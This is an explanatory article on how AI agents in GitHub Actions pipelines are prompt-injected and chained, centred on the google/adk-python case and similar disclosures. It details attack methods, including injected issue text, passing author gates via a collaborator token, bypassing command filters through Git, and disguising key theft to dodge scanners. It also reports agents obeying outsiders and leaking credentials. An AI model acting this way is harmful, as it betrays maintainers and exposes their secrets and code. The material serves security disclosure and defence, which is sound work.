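# Privilege boundary failures between AI agents in CI/CD pipelines

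## How build pipelines give agents authority, and how one agent calls another

A CI/CD pipeline (continuous integration and continuous delivery) is automation that builds, tests and releases software in response to events in the project's repository, the shared store of its code, bug reports and proposed changes. Many projects now run AI agents inside these pipelines to sort incoming bug reports, review code and draft fixes. An agent is a language model connected to tools, so its output can change files, post comments or run commands. In *Demystifying and Detecting Agentic Workflow Injection Vulnerabilities in GitHub Actions*, Wang, Hou and colleagues (2026) gathered 13,392 automation files that run agents. The files came from 10,792 repositories on GitHub, a code-hosting service.

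These agents read text written by strangers, because anyone with an account can usually open an issue (a bug report or request) in a public repository. They also hold credentials, without which they could do little. A privilege boundary separates parties with different authority, and a request should cross it only after a check. The boundary between two agents fails when an outsider (someone without write access to the repository) steers an agent that has few permissions, and that agent's output then starts or instructs another agent that has more. This can happen without any software malfunctioning, because the weakness usually lies in how maintainers have connected the parts.

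### From a stranger's issue to an agent's action

Suppose an outsider opens an issue to report that a program crashes on start. GitHub registers the new issue as an event and checks the repository's workflows, which are files that define which events start which automated jobs, and with what permissions. If a workflow lists newly opened issues as a trigger, GitHub Actions, the company's automation service, starts a run and sends each job to a runner, the machine that executes it. Each job is a sequence of steps, and each step either runs a command or calls a reusable component, which GitHub calls an action. Some actions are designed to launch an agent. Wang and colleagues give claude-code-action, codex-action and run-gemini-cli as examples.

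The runner has authority before the agent reads anything. At the start of every job, GitHub creates a job token (`GITHUB_TOKEN`), a short-lived credential for the repository that contains the workflow. According to GitHub, the token expires when the job finishes, or after at most six hours on GitHub's own runners and 24 hours on a project's own machines. Maintainers can limit the token's permissions with a `permissions` entry in the workflow file. GitHub then sets every permission the entry omits to no access, except read access to basic repository metadata. The job may also receive secrets, which are stored values such as the key for the model provider or the password for a package registry.

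Next, the harness, which is the software that assembles the model's context, offers it tools and carries out its tool calls, builds the prompt. The maintainer has written part of it, such as an instruction to choose a label for the issue. The rest comes from the stranger, because GitHub passes the issue's title and body to the workflow as fields of the event record, and the workflow copies them into the prompt. The model replies with a tool call, and the harness uses the job token to add a label or a comment, so the stranger's text has influenced an action that the stranger had no permission to take.

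### Prompt injection, the lethal trifecta and the confused deputy

Most outsiders only describe their crash, but a hostile one can put text into the issue that the agent treats as an instruction. This is called prompt injection. The *GitHub Actions Security Cheat Sheet* from OWASP, a non-profit that publishes security guidance, lists it as a risk wherever an AI assistant triages issues or reviews pull requests in a workflow. The risk arises because the model receives the maintainer's instructions and the stranger's text as one stream of language, with no dependable marker of which part carries authority. Pipelines had a related problem before agents, called script injection, in which an attacker supplies text that a command interpreter runs as code. Wang and colleagues point out that an attack on an agent doesn't need valid code, since ordinary prose is enough if it changes what the agent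 decides.

The amount of harm depends on what else the agent can reach. In 2025 the software developer Simon Willison used the term "lethal trifecta" for the combination of access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to send information out. An attacker can make an agent with all three leak the data. A triage agent in a public repository often has all three by default because it reads issues, runs in an environment that holds secrets, and posts publicly. The trifecta only covers data theft, and an agent that holds no secrets may still damage the code if it can write to the repository. Maintainers can also miss the risk of theft if they check for the trifecta one agent at a time. If a triage agent reads strangers' issues and a release agent holds the secrets, each may lack the full combination, but a channel from the triage agent to the release agent can complete it.

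This fault is an example of an older problem in computer security called the confused deputy, in which a program is tricked into using its own authority on behalf of someone who lacks it. Norm Hardy introduced the term in 1988 with the story of a compiler that had permission to write to a directory containing billing records. A user without that permission named the billing file as the compiler's output file, and the compiler overwrote it. The user was allowed to name an output file, but nothing connected the compiler's write permission to the user it was acting for. A pipeline agent is in the same position whenever it uses the repository's token to follow a suggestion in an issue.

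### Which events start which workflows

GitHub has several rules that limit what an outsider can trigger. It designed them with code in mind, and some suit agents better than others.

The clearest case is the pull request, a proposal to merge changes, which an outsider normally prepares in a fork (a personal copy of the repository). A pull request can start a workflow through two triggers. GitHub's *Securely using pull_request_target* explains that the `pull_request` trigger runs the workflow file from the proposed merge, so an outsider working from a fork controls that file. For these runs, GitHub therefore makes the job token read-only and withholds other secrets, and a maintainer may have to approve the run under the rules in GitHub's *Approving workflow runs from forks*. The `pull_request_target` trigger instead runs the workflow file from the project's default branch. Because the project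 wrote that file, GitHub supplies the secrets and a token that can have write access.

That arrangement is safe only while the job does not execute the fork's code. Maintainers have often broken this condition by fetching the outsider's branch and running its tests, a mistake known as a "pwn request". In June 2026 GitHub (2026) changed its standard component for fetching code so that it refuses the usual forms of this mistake. From December 2, 2026, a month later than first planned, public repositories will also block the `pull_request_target` trigger unless a policy explicitly allows it, according to GitHub's *pull_request_target blocked by default December 2* (2026).

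Neither measure addresses instructions written in plain language. An agent running under `pull_request_target` can follow an instruction in a pull request's description without executing any of the pull request's code. The safer trigger withholds secrets, including the key that an agent normally needs to reach its model, which gives maintainers who want AI review of outside contributions a reason to pick the riskier one. The new default does not change the triggers for issues and comments, which triage agents depend on. GitHub warns in its guidance that a workflow started by a comment can be vulnerable to a pwn request in the same way.

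Workflows triggered by issues and comments rely heavily on a gate, a condition that decides whether the workflow may run. A common gate checks the author association, a field in which GitHub records how the account that posted a comment relates to the repository. Workflows that start powerful agents often accept only the repository's owner, members of the organisation that owns it, and collaborators, who have accepted an invitation to work on it. GitHub (2026) has since added central rules that let an organisation restrict who triggers workflows and through which events. Both kinds of control depend on the account that acted and do not establish the text's provenance, the record of where it came from. This matters when an account's comments are written by a model that has just read a stranger's issue.

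### Why the choice of token matters

An automated job can cause events by adding a label, posting a comment or pushing a commit. Whether those events start further workflows depends on the credential the job used. According to GitHub's *Triggering a workflow*, events a job causes using the job token don't start new runs, with a few exceptions. Events it causes using a personal access token, which acts as a user account and usually outlives the job, do start new runs, as do events it causes using the token of a GitHub App, an integration with its own identity.

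| What the job does | With the job token | With a personal access token or App token |
|---|---|---|
| Posts a comment, adds a label or pushes a commit | No new run | Starts any workflow set to respond |
| Opens or updates a pull request | Runs wait until a user with write access approves them | Runs start without that approval |
| Sends a dispatch event, an explicit request to start a workflow | Starts the workflow | Starts the workflow |

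GitHub says the rule is meant to stop workflows from triggering each other in an endless loop, but it also works as a privilege boundary. If a triage agent posts a comment with the job token, that comment cannot trigger a coding agent that listens for comments, even if an outsider has manipulated what the triage agent writes.

Using a personal access token removes that protection and may also defeat the author-association gate, because the comment appears under the name of the token's owner. If the owner is a maintainer, GitHub reports a maintainer's association, and the gate lets through a request that began in a stranger's issue. An App token also starts workflows, but its comments appear under the App's own name, so a gate limited to owners, members and collaborators should block them unless the project has listed that bot as a permitted caller.

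Maintainers may use the stronger credential because the job token lacks a permission they need, or because they want one workflow to start another, for which GitHub's documentation recommends an App token or a personal access token. In the documentation's example, a workflow runs whenever someone opens an issue, which any outsider can do. It uses a personal access token to add a "triage" label, and the label starts any workflows that respond to labels. This is harmless when the label is fixed, but if an agent chooses the label after reading the issue, the outsider gains some influence over which workflow runs next.

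Some workflows no longer need a stored personal token. For example, GitHub now lets its Copilot command-line agent run in a workflow with the job token. But even when maintainers use only the job token, it doesn't fully prevent one workflow from starting another, because dispatch events are exempt from the restriction. An agent whose token has permission to send these events can start another workflow directly and pass it up to 65,535 characters of input, more than enough for a page of instructions.

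### Four routes from one agent to another

An agent-to-agent call is any event in which one agent's output starts or instructs another. In a pipeline, the output can travel through a comment, a job output, a shared file or cache, or direct delegation. GitHub's rules cover some of these routes much more fully than others.

Comments are the most visible way for one agent to call another. Many projects use slash commands, short keywords that a workflow looks for in a discussion. A triage agent might confirm that an issue describes a real spelling mistake and post the project's keyword for documentation fixes, which starts a documentation agent that opens a pull request with the correction. The triage agent needs a personal or App token to start the other agent this way, but it can still instruct that agent with only the job token. A comment posted with the job token stays in the thread, and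 when a maintainer later calls the agent for a legitimate reason, the harness may load the whole discussion into its context, even though the gate checked only the maintainer's comment.

A job output is a value that one job hands to a later job in the same workflow. Passing it creates no new event, so the token rule doesn't apply. Wang and colleagues describe a simplified version of a real example from the repository of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. When someone opens an issue, one job passes the issue's title and body to the agent and asks for suitable labels. The agent's final message becomes the job's output, and a separate job reads the labels from it and applies them. The workflow allows any user to start the agent, which it must do to label issues from strangers.

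Wang and colleagues distinguish two ways the outsider can influence the workflow. The outsider's text can change how the agent uses its own tools, or it can change the agent's answer and so affect the script that consumes it. In the Codex workflow, that consumer is a short script that applies labels. If an agent replaced the script, the answer would become part of that agent's prompt. Splitting the work between jobs can still be good practice, because the job that reads the outsider's text then needs no write permission. But this only helps if the later job treats the answer as data, for instance by accepting only labels from a fixed list.

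Files can carry instructions between agents that run further apart in time. One agent might write a summary of the project's coding conventions, which an agent that drafts release notes loads the following week. If the harness loads such a file as trusted instructions, the agent gives text planted in it more weight than text in an issue. This variant is called config-file injection. The file can reach the later agent through the repository, as an artifact (a file that a job saves for later use), or through the cache, where workflows store downloaded components to save time. GitHub advises maintainers to treat artifacts from other workflows as untrusted data, since a fork may have supplied the contents.

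For years, the cache was a particularly easy way for an untrusted workflow to affect a trusted one. GitHub acknowledges in *Read-only Actions cache for untrusted triggers* (2026) that until June 2026 every workflow could write to the default branch's cache, even one that an outsider had started by commenting. A trusted workflow would later restore the altered entry and could run an attacker's code. Workflows that people without write access can trigger now have read-only access to that cache, unless a maintainer turns the restriction off. Trust again depends on the type of event that starts the workflow. GitHub treats pushes as coming only from collaborators, so a commit that an agent pushes with a collaborator's token starts a trusted run.

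Direct delegation happens inside the harness. A review agent may have a tool that launches a sub-agent, a second model session with its own context and a task that the first agent writes, such as counting the tests in a folder and reporting the number. This all happens within a single GitHub job, so there is no event to filter, no author to look up and no new token to narrow. If the sub-agent has tools that its parent lacks, such as a command shell, only the harness can check whether the parent should be able to use them through the sub-agent. The sub-agent may also have less information than its parent about where the request came from, because it receives the parent's wording of the task and perhaps not the issue behind it.

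### How a pipeline amplifies privilege

Goel (2026), in *Security Risks in Tool-Enabled AI Agents*, explains why a pipeline can undo the protection of running an agent in a sandbox, a restricted environment without production credentials. He describes an agent in terms of four things: the model *M*, its tools *T*, the environment *E* where they run, and the authority *P* available to it. Risk arises when *P* exceeds what the task requires and spreads through the tools, especially under the influence of untrusted input. Much of that authority is ambient, meaning that a tool has it simply because it runs where credentials are present.

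In one of Goel's scenarios, a development agent reads repository content and can trigger workflows. The agent runs in a sandbox, but the workflows run elsewhere, with production credentials, network access and permission to deploy software. Restricting *E* therefore doesn't restrict what the agent can cause, and Goel calls the pipeline a privilege amplification mechanism. In his example, the agent processes a pull request, follows malicious comments in the code, and triggers a deployment that nobody has approved. The agent may also be able to read workflow logs that contain tokens.

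On this account, an agent's authority should be assessed together with that of every workflow it can start. How much a workflow adds depends on how much the agent controls what it does. A workflow that always runs the same tests on the same branch adds very little, but one that executes a script the agent wrote, or passes the agent's text to a second agent as its task, may give the first agent access to nearly all of the workflow's authority.

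Goel also ran a small experiment with an agent built on OpenAI's GPT-5.1 and given five tools, one of which ran pipelines. He ran each of four scenarios ten times without defences and ten times with simple ones. Without defences, the agent went beyond its task in 40% of runs where it had a shell but needed only to read and write files, 90% of runs where a repository file contained injected instructions, and 100% of runs in the other two scenarios, where secrets were in the environment or a pipeline script sent secrets out. He reports that the simple defences substantially reduced unsafe behaviour. The percentages don't show how often real pipelines fail, because the experiment used one model, ten runs per condition and scenarios built to expose the fault. No scenario had one agent calling another. Still, the results make it hard to argue that the model will reliably notice the problem and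 decline.

Goel rates human approval highest among defences for sensitive operations, although it adds delay and tired reviewers may approve everything. GitHub has built a version of it into its platform. Pull requests opened by GitHub's standard automation account used to start no workflows, and some were accidentally merged untested. Since June 2026, they can run workflows after a user with write access approves. GitHub describes this requirement in *Bot-created pull requests can run workflows if approved* (2026) as a security measure to keep generated code from reaching sensitive information automatically. The requirement applies to pull requests made with the job token. If the agent opens the same pull request with a personal access token, the workflows start without approval.

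## The google/adk-python case

On August 3, 2026, the security company Pillar Security described two ways an outsider could have used one of Google's public-facing agents to start a more powerful one. The agents worked in google/adk-python, the repository for the Python version of Google's Agent Development Kit (ADK), a library for building agents. The fault was in the repository's automation, not in the package that developers install. The Hacker News, a security news site that checked the public record itself, makes the same distinction.

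In *I'll Just Call You*, Lisichkin (2026) describes how he found both routes for Pillar. In each, an agent posts a comment with a personal access token, and the comment starts another agent's workflow. The repository would have been an attractive target because malicious code in a release could have spread widely. The Russian security magazine Хакер, in *Исследователи вынудили ИИ-агента Google атаковать собственный репозиторий* (2026), puts the package's downloads above 90 million.

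### A triage agent with a collaborator's account

The repository ran a triage agent on pull requests from the public. The agent had three tools, which let it read, label and comment on a pull request. Its replies to *security* (2026), a pull request from the outside contributor DevVaibhav07, are typical. It thanked the contributor, pointed out that a licence-agreement check had failed, and asked how they had tested the change.

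An agent with only these tools could do little harm directly, but its comments carried more authority than might be expected from its tools. The maintainers had connected the agent to adk-bot, an ordinary user account rather than a GitHub App. They had made that account a collaborator on the repository and created a personal access token for it, so GitHub labelled the agent's comments "Collaborator".

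The maintainers also had an agent for their own use, which ran on Google's Gemini model. It started when someone posted a comment that opened with its name. A dispatching workflow checked that the commenter was an owner, member or collaborator, then passed the comment to the agent as its prompt. A related workflow used the same kind of comment to request a pull request review.

The triage agent posted with adk-bot's personal token instead of the job token, so its comments could both start the Gemini workflow and pass the workflow's gate. An outsider who could influence the beginning of a triage comment could therefore write the Gemini agent's instructions.

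Another researcher had already made the triage agent post a marker phrase in the real repository, which was evidence that outsiders could influence its comments. To test whether such a comment would start the second agent, Lisichkin built a replica of the setup with one of his own accounts in adk-bot's place. At first the model ignored his injected text because its instructions were to apply the project's contribution guidelines. It complied after he described handing off to the Gemini agent as a normal part of triage under those guidelines. Telling an agent to follow the project's rules is weak protection when an outsider can give it a convincing account of what they require.

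### How write access could produce a false review

Starting the Gemini agent did not give the outsider control of the code, because the agent's job token could write to issues and pull requests but could not push commits. The maintainers had also intended the agent to use only a set of GitHub tools provided through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting models to tools. But the configuration did not restrict the harness's built-in tools, which included a command shell. An outsider could use the shell to obtain the job token and send GitHub requests that the MCP tools did not offer.

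The token's write access to issues lets its holder edit or delete text that other people have posted, and its write access to pull requests lets the holder request reviewers and submit or dismiss reviews. The repository's settings also let GitHub's standard automation account approve changes, and Lisichkin found an earlier pull request that the account had approved after a collaborator called the Gemini reviewer.

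In Lisichkin's scenario, an attacker builds a reputation through genuine contributions, then submits a pull request that combines a real fix with malicious code. The attacker later uses the Gemini agent's token to falsify the discussion on that pull request, so that a collaborator's comment appears to request an automated review and the automation account appears to have carried it out and approved the change. Lisichkin staged this in his replica with two accounts, one playing the triager and the other a maintainer.

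A maintainer would still have had to merge the pull request. In the observed process, a collaborator triages an outside contribution and assigns a reviewer, then a member of the organisation approves and merges it. No workflow merged a contribution just because a bot had approved it, so the false trail could only work by persuading that member. GitHub marks edited comments and keeps their history, so a careful reader could have found signs of tampering. But the approval itself would have come from the genuine automation account, and a busy maintainer might have seen no reason to look further.

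### The issue-fixing agent

Over the weekend after Lisichkin found the first route, the maintainers added agents built with the Antigravity SDK, a Google library for agents that can edit files and run commands. One of these agents analysed issues from the public and posted its report as adk-bot. Another wrote a fix and opened a pull request when an owner, member or collaborator posted a particular command under an issue. The Hacker News found a June 4 pull request that shows this automation in use.

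The project's instructions require a person to approve any repair after the analysis. The agents used skills, which are files of instructions for a particular kind of task. Google's *adk-issue* directs the agent to analyse the issue without changing anything, present a report and ask the user for approval. Google's *adk-issue-fix* (2026) allows the agent to begin only after the user has approved. This works when a developer is at the keyboard. In the pipeline, a collaborator's comment took the place of that approval, and adk-bot's comments qualified because it was a collaborator.

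An outsider could therefore open an issue with text that led the analysis agent to post the command that starts the fixing agent. The gate would accept the comment because of the account that posted it, and the fixing agent would start without a maintainer's approval. The fixing agent would then read the issue's title, body and comments, so the outsider's text would reach it directly as well as through the analysis agent.

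The fixing agent's job held three valuable credentials:

- adk-bot's personal access token
- a Google API key
- a key for a Google Cloud service account, which is an account that software uses in place of a person

The workflow file also declared write access to the repository's contents, but this applied only to the job token, and the agent used adk-bot's token instead. A maintainer could not have told from the workflow's permissions what the agent was able to do.

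### Why the command filter failed

The maintainers had tried to limit the Antigravity agents to working with the repository by filtering the commands they could run. The filter rejected any command containing characters with a special meaning to the shell, such as those that join one command to another. It accepted the remaining commands only if the program's name was that of Git or GitHub's command-line tool.

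Git can launch other programs, because developers often want it to run their own scripts at certain points in their work. So a command can start with Git, contain none of the forbidden characters and still run code an attacker chose. The Hacker News confirmed from Git's documentation that the feature in question works this way.

The filter also covered only the tool that ran commands. The agents had other tools for writing files, and the maintainers had left all of them enabled. An agent could write a script that the filter never checked, then run it with an approved program. Each tool might have looked reasonable on its own, but together they let the agent execute arbitrary code on the runner.

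Even if the filter had prevented this, an agent could still have changed things on GitHub under adk-bot's account without evading the filter, because the two approved programs ran with that account's token. A list of permitted programs provides security only if each program is safe with every argument the agent can give it, every file it can read and every credential it can use. Few development tools meet that condition, because their purpose is to run and change code.

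### How much the second agent added

Pillar presents each route as a step from a weak agent to a strong one. The table compares the agents by what could start them, what they could do and which credentials their jobs reportedly held.

| Agent | Who could start it | Tools | Reported credentials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pull-request triage | Anyone who opened a pull request | Read, label and comment | adk-bot's token, Google API key, cloud key |
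| Gemini agent | Owners, members and collaborators | GitHub tools and an unrestricted shell | Job token with write access to issues and pull requests |
| Issue analysis | Anyone who opened an issue | File tools and filtered commands | adk-bot's token, Google API key, cloud key |
| Issue fixing | Owners, members and collaborators | File tools and filtered commands | adk-bot's token, Google API key, cloud key |

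In the first chain, the second agent gave an outsider tools that the first agent lacked. DevVaibhav07 reported that the public triage workflows ran with the same three secrets that the Gemini fixing agent later held. But the triage agent could not run commands or read files on the runner, so an outsider who controlled its output could not reach those secrets. Starting the fixing agent gave the outsider a shell, although in a job whose token had narrower permissions. The separation between the two agents had therefore protected the secrets until adk-bot's comment bypassed it.

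The issue-fixing chain is different because the two agents had almost the same powers. The maintainers ran both through one script, with the same tools and the same faulty filter. Only a written rule restricted the analysis agent to reading. Google's *adk-issue-analyze* (2026) prohibited it from modifying code or using file-editing tools, but the harness still made those tools available. An outsider who could persuade this agent to post a command might also have persuaded it to break the rule and use its own tools, without involving the fixing agent.

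Another contributor, adilburaksen (2026), pointed out in *fix(scripts): confine run_antigravity file tools to the workspace* that the file-reading tool could open any file on the runner. An injected instruction could make an agent read the file that held its cloud credentials and copy the contents into its public report. This even simpler attack would need neither a second agent nor any code execution. The argument rests on a reading of the code, not on a demonstrated attack, but it fits the configuration that Lisichkin and The Hacker News describe. The proposed fix would have confined the file tools to the project's folder. One of the affected agents analysed the proposal, called the weakness critical, and recommended that the maintainers approve the fix.

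The fixing agent probably helped an attacker mainly because its task was more convenient. It was instructed to edit files and run commands, so a malicious request to do those things would have seemed less unusual to it than to an agent told to change nothing. That might have made an attack more reliable, but nobody has published success rates for the two agents. The fixing job does not appear to have held any secret that the analysis job lacked. A better gate between the two agents would have closed the route Pillar demonstrated, but most of the danger would have remained because the job that read strangers' issues already held the credentials.

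DevVaibhav07 proposed a different fix on June 5. The contributor had opened an issue and a discussion from an outside account, seen that both started agents, and suggested copying the Gemini workflow's author check into three ungated workflows. This would have stopped strangers from starting the triage agents directly, but it would also have removed much of the reason for having those agents. It would not have fixed the Gemini workflow's check itself. Lisichkin had reported to Google three days earlier that adk-bot could pass it.

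### Evidence from the replica and open questions

Lisichkin's evidence for the first chain comes from his replica, where the workflows worked together as he had predicted and a model in the triage agent's position could be manipulated into starting the next agent. Some confirmation comes from Google's repository, where the triage agent had already posted another researcher's text and adk-bot's collaborator status was publicly visible. Lisichkin does not claim to have run the whole chain against Google's repository, and he does not say how many attempts it took in the replica.

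For the issue-fixing chain, he made a video in which an injected issue causes the bot's personal access token to be stolen and sent to an outside server. It is unclear whether this was adk-bot's real token or a stand-in. The Hacker News asked Pillar about the test environment and the access to credentials but had received no answer when it published.

The scope of adk-bot's token is also unknown. Lisichkin thinks it was probably a classic token, an older type that GitHub does not let owners restrict to selected repositories. He could not confirm this from public data, and he says the token's access might have been limited to public repositories. In his disclosure timeline, however, he writes that the token "remained broadly scoped" on July 2, without explaining how he knew.

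This uncertainty matters most for the main branch. Neither account establishes that adk-bot could push to it. The fixing workflow had the bot create its own fork, push a branch there and open a pull request. This is consistent with the bot lacking write access to the main branch, but some projects use forks and pull requests even for accounts that have it. Branch protection rules might also have blocked a direct push, even if the token allowed one.

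If an attacker had gained that kind of access, the published package could have been affected. In February 2026, Google moved the project's release process, including publication to PyPI, the public index from which developers install Python packages, into GitHub Actions in the same repository (Google, 2026). The public evidence does not show that adk-bot's token could start or alter that process.

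Google told Pillar that the cloud key's service account had access to Vertex AI, its platform for running AI models, in a project set aside for managing GitHub. Google did not disclose the account's other permissions, so the key may have been of limited use, or it may have given access to other resources in that project. Such credentials can be powerful. Pillar Security's *A WIF Of Fresh Access* reports that in a separate case, involving Google's Gemini command-line agent, an attack gained Editor access to a cloud project.

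There is no public evidence that anyone used either route in a real attack, and Хакер reports that Pillar found no compromised releases. However, Lisichkin gave Google a log of injection attempts that other people had made across the repository. These attempts make the threat more credible, but they do not show that anyone stole an agent's credentials.

At least one record overstates the case. The OECD's *AI Agent-to-Agent Attack Exposes Security Flaws in Google's ADK for Python*, an entry in a database of AI incidents, classifies it as an incident rather than a hazard on the grounds that the attacks had demonstrated harm. An AI system wrote that explanation, and the OECD states that the site's entries do not represent its official views. The researcher demonstrated an attack under his own control, so "hazard" seems more accurate.

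### Google's fix and the dispute over severity

Lisichkin reported the first chain to Google's reward programme for open-source vulnerabilities on June 2, 2026, and the second on June 5. Google acknowledged each report on the day it arrived, accepted both, and passed them to the team responsible. It then deleted the issue-analysis and issue-fixing workflows, and a third that analysed pull requests, in a patch with an author date of June 9. According to The Hacker News, Google wrote in the commit message that these workflows processed untrusted content while holding broad repository credentials.

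That explanation goes beyond the command one agent could post to start another and identifies the combination that made the analysis agent dangerous even without the fixing agent. On June 17 a maintainer told adilburaksen that the team had intentionally removed the whole system and would not bring it back.

Lisichkin confirmed on July 2 that the workflows were gone, and Google confirmed the fix on July 21. The Hacker News checked again on August 4 and found none of the three files. For the Gemini chain, Google says only that it hardened the repository, and no comparable list of changes is public. Removing the workflows did not by itself reduce adk-bot's authority, so the July 2 remark about its token matters.

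Google and Pillar agree on the faults but disagree on how serious they are. On July 9 Google declined to reward the first report. Its panel accepted that an attacker could steal the token and tamper with a pull request, but noted that a maintainer would still have to merge the malicious code. The programme does not reward reports of software supply chain attacks that depend on social engineering, which means deceiving a person. Google instead credited the finding on its honourable mentions page.

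This is a reasonable assessment of the first chain. The attacker would have needed time to build trust, a malicious pull request that got through initial triage, and a member who accepted the false review. Lisichkin himself credits branch protection, human review and the separation of duties with keeping the repository from being compromised. Still, the merge requirement protects less against this attack than against an ordinary malicious contribution, because the attack falsifies the information the maintainer relies on to decide.

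In his broader answer to Google, he argues that a public triage agent and a review agent reserved for maintainers are each reasonable, and that limiting their tokens is good practice. The weakness appeared only when one agent could start the other, so reviewing each component in isolation would have missed it. This is a good argument for examining the connections between agents, but it does not show that the first chain was more severe than Google judged, since a fault can be hard to find and still have a limited effect.

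Google gave a different reason for its lower assessment of the second chain. On July 16 it told Pillar that code would have to pass through an internal import and review step before reaching the codebase. The import uses Copybara, a Google tool for moving code between repositories. The public history gives this some support, because the February commit that changed the release process has a revision number from Piper, Google's internal code store.

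Internal review can stop malicious code, but it doesn't prevent an attacker from using a stolen credential. Someone with adk-bot's token could act on GitHub as a collaborator, and someone with the cloud key could use any resource the service account could access. Neither would need a maintainer to merge anything, so Google's point about social engineering applies much less to this chain. The chain's severity depends largely on permissions that Google has not fully disclosed. The reward panel had not announced a decision on the second report when Lisichkin published his account.

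Pillar and Google differ less on the remedy. Pillar recommends giving each agent its own narrowly limited identity, and Google recommends a separate service account for each agent in its later reference design for ADK agents, according to Help Net Security's *Google’s $10,000 refund test shows why AI agents need zero trust* (2026).

### The claim to be first

Lisichkin calls the case "the first practical, real-world case of agent-to-agent exploitation" in a production system. *I'll just call you*, Lisichkin's poster for the DEF CON 34 security conference, is more careful and describes "one of the first documented" paths of this kind towards a possible supply-chain compromise. *Експерти б'ють на сполох*, a Ukrainian news report by РБК-Україна based on coverage in The Register, is less careful and presents the case as the world's first agent-against-agent attack method.

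The stronger wording is hard to verify because it depends on what counts as an agent, as exploitation and as a production system, and the account does not describe a search for earlier cases. "Exploitation" could also suggest that someone carried out the full attack on the live repository. The public evidence supports only the narrower claim that a production repository contained the fault and that a researcher demonstrated the first chain in a replica. Adk-bot was also a confused deputy, a type of fault much older than AI agents.

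Pillar sells products for testing and protecting AI systems, and in its account it urges security executives to start planning for this class of attack. This commercial interest is a reason for caution about the claim of novelty, but it casts little doubt on the technical finding. Google accepted both reports and deleted the workflows behind the second chain, and outside contributors independently found related weaknesses in the same automation. On novelty, the evidence supports no more than the poster's claim that the case is "one of the first documented".

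## Other reported attacks on agents in pipelines

Researchers were reporting attacks on pipeline agents by December 2025, eight months before Pillar published the google/adk-python case. In most of these attacks, a stranger opens an issue or pull request, and an agent follows instructions in it. The attacks differ in the second hop, the step that extends the stranger's influence from that agent to something with more authority. In the ADK chains, the second hop was a comment that started another agent.

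In the other cases, the second step of the attack was a stolen credential, a request to start a workflow, a poisoned cache or a change the agent had written. Only the ADK chains involve two agents. The rest involve one agent and either an ordinary automated job, a cloud account or a human reviewer. Several researchers stopped once they had a credential and did not test what it gave access to.

### Credentials leaked through the agent's own tools

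In *PromptPwnd*, written for the code-scanning vendor Aikido, Rein Daelman described how a triage agent could publish its own credentials. His main example was the repository for Gemini CLI, Google's command-line coding agent, where a workflow placed the title and body of each new issue in an agent's prompt. The maintainers had passed this text through environment variables, a standard precaution against script injection. This kept the shell from running the text as code, but the text still reached the model.

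The job held a key for the model provider, a cloud access token and a job token that could write to issues and pull requests. The agent could also edit issues, which is reasonable for triage. Daelman wrote an issue that presented his instructions as part of the project's guidance, and the agent copied the provider key and the job token into the issue's public text. The project had given one agent both the secrets and a public place to write. A list of permitted commands would not have prevented the leak, because the command that caused it was on the list.

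Daelman tested this in a private copy of the repository with test credentials, and he says Google fixed the workflow within four days of Aikido's report. His broader claims have less support. Aikido says at least five Fortune 500 companies are affected, but Daelman adds that only some of the workflows have confirmed exploit paths. He also calls the work the first confirmed demonstration of its kind in one passage and "one of the first" in another. CyberScoop attributed the claim of being first to him.

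In April 2026 the security researcher Aonan Guan, working with Zhengyu Liu and Gavin Zhong of Johns Hopkins University, showed that the same attack pattern worked on agents from three companies. He called it Comment and Control because GitHub carries both the attacker's instructions and the stolen data. According to SecurityWeek's *Claude Code, Gemini CLI, GitHub Copilot Agents Vulnerable to Prompt Injection*, all three companies confirmed the findings. Anthropic's Claude Code Security Review followed instructions in a pull request title and published credentials as if they were a security finding. Google's Gemini CLI Action revealed its provider key after Guan's group combined an issue title with several comments.

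The third target, GitHub's Copilot agent, had more protection. It starts work only when a user assigns it an issue, so Guan hid his instructions in a part of the issue that GitHub does not display. The user would see a harmless request. GitHub had also put three safeguards around the model, and Guan's account, which ThreatCluster's *Comment And Control Prompt Injection Credential Theft* (2026) reproduces, describes a gap in each:

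- GitHub removed credentials from the environment of the agent's shell, but other processes on the same machine kept them, and the shell could inspect those processes.
- A scanner checked outgoing commits for credentials but recognised them only in their usual form.
- A firewall restricted network connections but had to allow GitHub itself, where the agent sends its commits.

The agent committed four credentials to a pull request, including one labelled as a personal access token. Such a token could have allowed a second hop, but Guan's demonstration ended with the theft.

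The attack on Anthropic's reviewer also has a precondition, which Guan acknowledges. The project must have chosen a trigger such as `pull_request_target`, so projects that kept the default were much less exposed than the demonstration might suggest.

The companies left most of the design in place. Anthropic rated the fault critical but blocked only the program Guan had used to inspect processes. Google added warnings to the agent's system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before any task. Guan told SecurityWeek that neither change removed the underlying problem, though he had not tried to fully bypass Anthropic's fix. GitHub first closed the report as a known issue it could not reproduce, then reopened it and described the exposure as an architectural limitation.

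In June 2026 Microsoft reported a similar gap in the Claude Code action, the component that runs Anthropic's agent in a GitHub workflow. When a project lets people without write access start the agent, the action strips secrets from the environment of the agent's shell and can also run the shell in a sandbox. But the file-reading tool ran inside the main program, outside those protections, and could open the system's record of that program's environment, which contained the provider key.

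Microsoft's researchers disguised their request as a compliance review and had the model alter the key when writing it out. These steps kept the model from refusing to reveal the key and GitHub's secret scanner from detecting it. The researchers reported the fault on April 29, and Anthropic blocked access to the sensitive system files on May 5.

Microsoft ran the attack in its own lab, with only one agent. The key it obtained would let an attacker use the model provider at the project's expense but would not by itself give access to the repository, though other credentials in the same environment might have. The Copilot and Claude Code faults have the same cause. Engineers had removed the secrets from the shell, where they expected an attack, but the agent could still reach them by another path.

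### Starting a workflow with a stolen token

A similar oversight in the gemini-cli repository could have given an outsider write access to the code. Lisichkin, who later reported the ADK chains, found it through another Google repository, google/draco. According to *My Agentic Trust Issues* (Lisichkin, 2026), one of Pillar's scanners flagged draco's triage workflow, and he tested it by opening an issue. The agent posted real secrets in the issue, including the provider key and Google Cloud credentials. Lisichkin erased the text immediately, and Google dealt with the leak in less than a day.

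The attack on the gemini-cli repository, which used the same template, took more steps. Its maintainers had deliberately kept the job token out of the agent's environment and noted in the workflow that the agent handled untrusted input. But an earlier step in the job used GitHub's standard component for fetching code, which by default saves the token to disk in Git's settings file, and the agent could read that file.

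The token could not change the repository's code, but it could start other workflows by sending dispatch events. One of these workflows, a quick test of the software, had write access to the repository's contents and let whoever started it choose which version of the code to test. An outsider could have pointed it at code in a fork, and that code would have run with access to a second job token that could push to the main repository.

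The test job was ordinary automation with no model in it. Its design makes sense if only people who can already change the code can start it. That assumption no longer held once a job that read strangers' issues had a token that could start workflows. An author check might not have caught the problem, because the dispatch event would have carried a valid token issued to the project's own automation.

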